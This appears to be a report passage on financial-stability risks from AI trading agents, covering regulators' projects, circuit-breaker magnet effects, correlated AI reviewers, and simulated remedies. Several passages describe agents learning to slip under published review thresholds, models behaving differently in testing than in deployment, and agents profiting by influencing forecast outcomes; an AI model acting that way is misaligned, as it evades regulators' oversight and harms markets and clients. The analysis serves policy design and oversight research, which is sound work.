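Current rules were written for conventional trading, and those on algorithms mostly concern one firm at a time. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) describes the Board's document as a call for financial institutions to create safeguards. The Board coordinates national regulators and can't impose rules itself. According to Business Quarter, the Board's 12 practices include management oversight, testing and incident handling.

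The Bank of England's most relevant research is Project Logos, a collaboration with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The project will compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026. In April, the Bank told a parliamentary committee that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It was responding to the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

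A market-wide stop would raise practical problems too. Regulators would need to know which orders came from AI agents, and firms can't always tell which system started a transaction or whom it was acting for. Stopping every agent would also remove the ones that were buying. If agents were placing £300 million of sell orders and £200 million of buy orders, stopping them all would remove only £100 million of net selling, and people who still wanted to sell would have fewer buyers.

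### Agents predict the overseer too

Traders try to predict regulators as well as each other, which can make a safeguard backfire. Suppose an exchange closes for the day if shares fall by 7%. An investor who needs cash by the evening plans to sell in the afternoon. She can wait if shares are down 2%, but if they are down 6%, the exchange may close before the afternoon, so she sells now. Her sale pushes the market closer to 7% and gives the next investor a stronger reason to hurry.

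Economists call this the *magnet effect*, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published an early model of it in 1994. In effect, the feedback gain rises as prices approach the threshold. A shock that would lower prices by 1% in total at a gain of 0.5 would lower them by 2.5% at a gain of 0.8.

The best-known example is from China in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% and trading paused. Within about six minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7%. On January 7, it reached the 7% limit only about two minutes after the pause, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

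The speed of the second fall suggests that people were rushing to sell before the market closed. But investors had other reasons to sell. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much of the fall the rule caused.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. In 2003, David Cho and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper limit on daily price changes, with only weak evidence of the same at the lower limit. In 2007, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain. When a Spanish share reached its limit, the exchange held a short auction instead of stopping trade for the day, so investors had less reason to hurry. US share trading halted for 15 minutes on four occasions in March 2020. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market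 without doing harm, though the group included the exchanges that operate the halts.

The magnet effect probably depends on what traders expect to lose when the halt begins. A short pause with a clear way to resume trading gives them less reason to sell early than a closure does. China's two thresholds were also close together, so traders returned from the first pause knowing that another 2-point fall would leave them unable to sell. The pause during the Flash Crash lasted five seconds and had no second threshold close to the first, and few traders could have seen it coming.

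Any published threshold can change behaviour in this way. If a regulator examines every sale above £50 million, agents can learn to sell £49 million, and 20 agents can together sell £980 million without triggering a review. If agents learn that a central bank buys bonds whenever prices fall by 15%, they can take larger risks because they expect it to limit their losses. An agent that learns from profits can do this without being told to evade the rule, because it only has to find that some actions earn more than others.

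Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to exploit, but agents could still estimate it from past interventions, and firms couldn't check whether the regulator was applying it fairly. A gradual limit is often better. For instance, an exchange could reduce the maximum order size a little for each percentage point the market fell. Traders would then have no single threshold to sell ahead of, though they might still sell a little earlier to avoid tighter limits.

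Breeden notes that some models behave differently in testing than in real situations. If every firm knows the scenario its agents must pass, developers can also train them for that scenario, and a good result will be weaker evidence of how they behave in other scenarios.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Since people can't check every action, firms may use AI systems to review their agents. Breeden also wants central banks to use agents to monitor the financial system, perhaps with a simulated copy of it. AI review works best if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the agents it reviews.

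Suppose 5% of an agent's orders contain a serious mistake, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. Then 0.5% of orders go through with a mistake. If the reviewer instead shares the agent's blind spot for half of the mistakes, catching none of those and 90% of the rest, the figure rises to 2.75%. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot lowers it only to about 2.5%. In the first case, adding a second reviewer whose errors were fully independent would have lowered the figure from 0.5% to 0.05%.

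*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, studied how common such overlap is. The researchers measured whether two models made the same mistakes more often than their accuracy alone would imply. Adjusting for accuracy is necessary because accurate models often agree. On yes-or-no questions, for example, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time even if their errors were independent.

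Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the judged models' accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. When they used a weaker model's answers to train a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had different knowledge. Later work, including Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios, is consistent with these findings.

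These results come from benchmarks and simulated decisions, so they don't establish how many mistakes a reviewer would miss at a bank. But they mean a firm shouldn't estimate that number from the reviewer's general accuracy. The firm should test the reviewer on mistakes its own agents have made, including some found by people or simple programs. It can also add checks that don't use a language model, such as a fixed limit on daily losses. A fixed limit doesn't share the agent's blind spots, but it catches only the problems its designers thought to measure.

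### Different models or different reactions?

The obvious way to make agents less similar is to run them on different models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compared this with other remedies in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings. The agents held 5% of a market of 20 large US shares, and the simulation used real returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent formed views on the shares, checked its client's risk and traded.

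Half of the agents sold shares when prices became more volatile. About 30% followed a rule to halve their holdings when a client's losses passed 15%. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades lowered the market over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

| Change | Effect on the worst selling | Effect on clients, in basis points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one with 80% of users | No change | +3 |
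| Large random differences added to agents' views | 12% worse | −226 |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | +40 |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | 52% smaller | −2 |
| A cap on the agents' trading when it surges | 35% smaller | 0 |
| The last three together | 63% smaller | +36 |

Changing the models didn't help because the agents' views mostly affected which shares they preferred. An agent that liked one share bought it and sold another, which hardly moved the market as a whole. The market fell when the risk rules made many agents sell everything at once, and those rules reacted to the same prices whichever model an agent used. Giving the agents different settings made them sell at different times.

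The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When they all followed the volatility rule, giving them different settings reduced the worst selling by 65%, and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When they all followed the loss rule, slower trading reduced it by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect. Kohli suggests that clients with different portfolios already reach the loss limit at different times, so varying the limit adds little.

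These results seem to conflict with Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit dependence on any single model, but Kohli also found a case where that advice works. When the provider used by 80% of agents gave them falsely pessimistic views for five days, the market fell by 105 basis points. When one of ten equal providers made the same error, the market fell by only 19. If the false information reached every provider, the fall was about 125 points whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. Using more providers therefore limits the damage when one of them fails, but it doesn't prevent selling caused by shared news or shared risk rules.

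Using different models also has drawbacks. A firm may have to accept a less accurate model, and supervisors have more systems to understand. Saxena and colleagues' experiments showed that mixing models doesn't reliably prevent bubbles. Nagaraj and Lee fear that agents will defer more to each other under stress, and mixing models wouldn't stop that. Splitting agents into groups that can't see each other would help only if the groups faced different conditions, and a market-wide panic would affect every group.

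The main objection to spreading trades over several days is that other traders can exploit it. High-frequency firms already seem to detect large orders from their first pieces. If everyone knew that agents took five days to sell, a fast trader could sell on the first day and buy back on the fifth. Clients would also wait longer to sell, which would hurt them if prices kept falling for other reasons. In Kohli's simulation, clients did slightly better on average because slower trading moved prices less, but no traders tried to get ahead of them. The agents also followed fixed rules, so none hurried to sell before the cap took effect.

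Kohli then replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. With the three measures in place, this fell to 2.5 points, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. In the 2008 replay, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom. The measures are therefore most useful in fast crashes. The exact figures matter less than the finding that varying how agents react can help more than varying what they believe.

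### Slower rounds of trading

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different way to slow markets down, called *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. In today's continuous markets, a firm that is five millionths of a second faster than its rivals can win every race to react to news. With an auction every tenth of a second, its speed would matter only if the news arrived in the last five millionths of a second of an interval, or 0.005% of the time. Otherwise the firms would have to compete by offering better prices.

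The researchers compared the prices of a futures contract on the S&P 500 and a fund that tracks the same index. Brief gaps between the two prices gave fast firms a chance to profit. As trading got faster, the duration of a typical gap fell from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011. This made the gaps harder to exploit, but the profit per gap stayed about the same.

Batch auctions would reduce this waste, but speed races involve little mutual prediction. A pause of a tenth of a second wouldn't stop funds from selling together over several hours, and it wouldn't hide the previous price, which Dou and colleagues' programs used to sustain collusion. Investors who trade related assets on different exchanges would also face extra risk if the auctions happened at different times, and exchanges that sell fast connections would lose income. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used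 to match orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

### Paying for being right in the end

Another approach is to reward agents for matching the eventual facts. A fund could pay for a forecast when it matches the company's reported earnings, instead of when it predicts the share price. A music service could ask listeners a month later whether they still like a song. Agents would then gain less from guessing what other agents will do, and in Morris and Shin's model that makes them more accurate.

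The obvious drawback is delay. If the facts take ten years to emerge, an agent must wait that long to learn from each forecast, and much of the result may be luck. Clients may also leave before the forecast proves right, which is the problem Keynes saw with long-term investing. A fund could judge forecasts by earlier facts, such as quarterly sales, but companies can raise those at the expense of later profits.

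Paying for accuracy is also risky when an agent can affect the outcome. An agent that earns money by correctly forecasting a company's failure may gain from making the failure more likely, for example by selling the company's bonds to raise its borrowing costs. The reward works best for facts the agent can't influence, so developers need to limit the agent's power over the outcome as well as decide how to score its forecasts.

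### Testing the whole population

Regulators could also test many firms' agents together in a simulated market before a crisis. This is the only remedy of these that tests for the fixed point directly. Regulators could raise the number of agents, give them all the same false report, or hide their trades from one another, and see how the total changes. The Bank of England already runs exercises in which financial firms respond over several rounds as they learn what the others have done. Breeden argues that AI makes this kind of work more important.

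The real market would still need monitoring, and Kohli proposes an index for this. It combines the day-to-day variation in the agents' total trading with the market's volatility and how far trades move prices. Kohli tested it in 240 simulated economies, using the index from the first half of each run to predict the worst selling in the second half. In economies that hadn't been used to fit the forecast, the index explained 56% of the variation in the worst selling. The similarity of the agents' views explained only 12%, and the concentration of model providers explained none.

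Firms wouldn't have to reveal individual clients' trades, because the index needs only totals. Each platform could add up its clients' trades, and a secure system could combine the platforms' totals and add a little random noise to protect privacy. With ten million clients, the noise had almost no effect on Kohli's measurements. But the index has been tested only on economies generated by the model that inspired it. If regulators used it to trigger a halt, agents would have another threshold to predict.

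To test a population of agents, a regulator would need more than totals. Firms would have to let it run their agents, which may contain valuable trade secrets, and developers may update an agent several times before testing is finished. A calm result wouldn't rule out later instability, since bubbles appeared late in Saxena and colleagues' experiment. Regulators would need to run long tests, repeat them whenever widely used agents changed, and include some agents that were trying to exploit the others.
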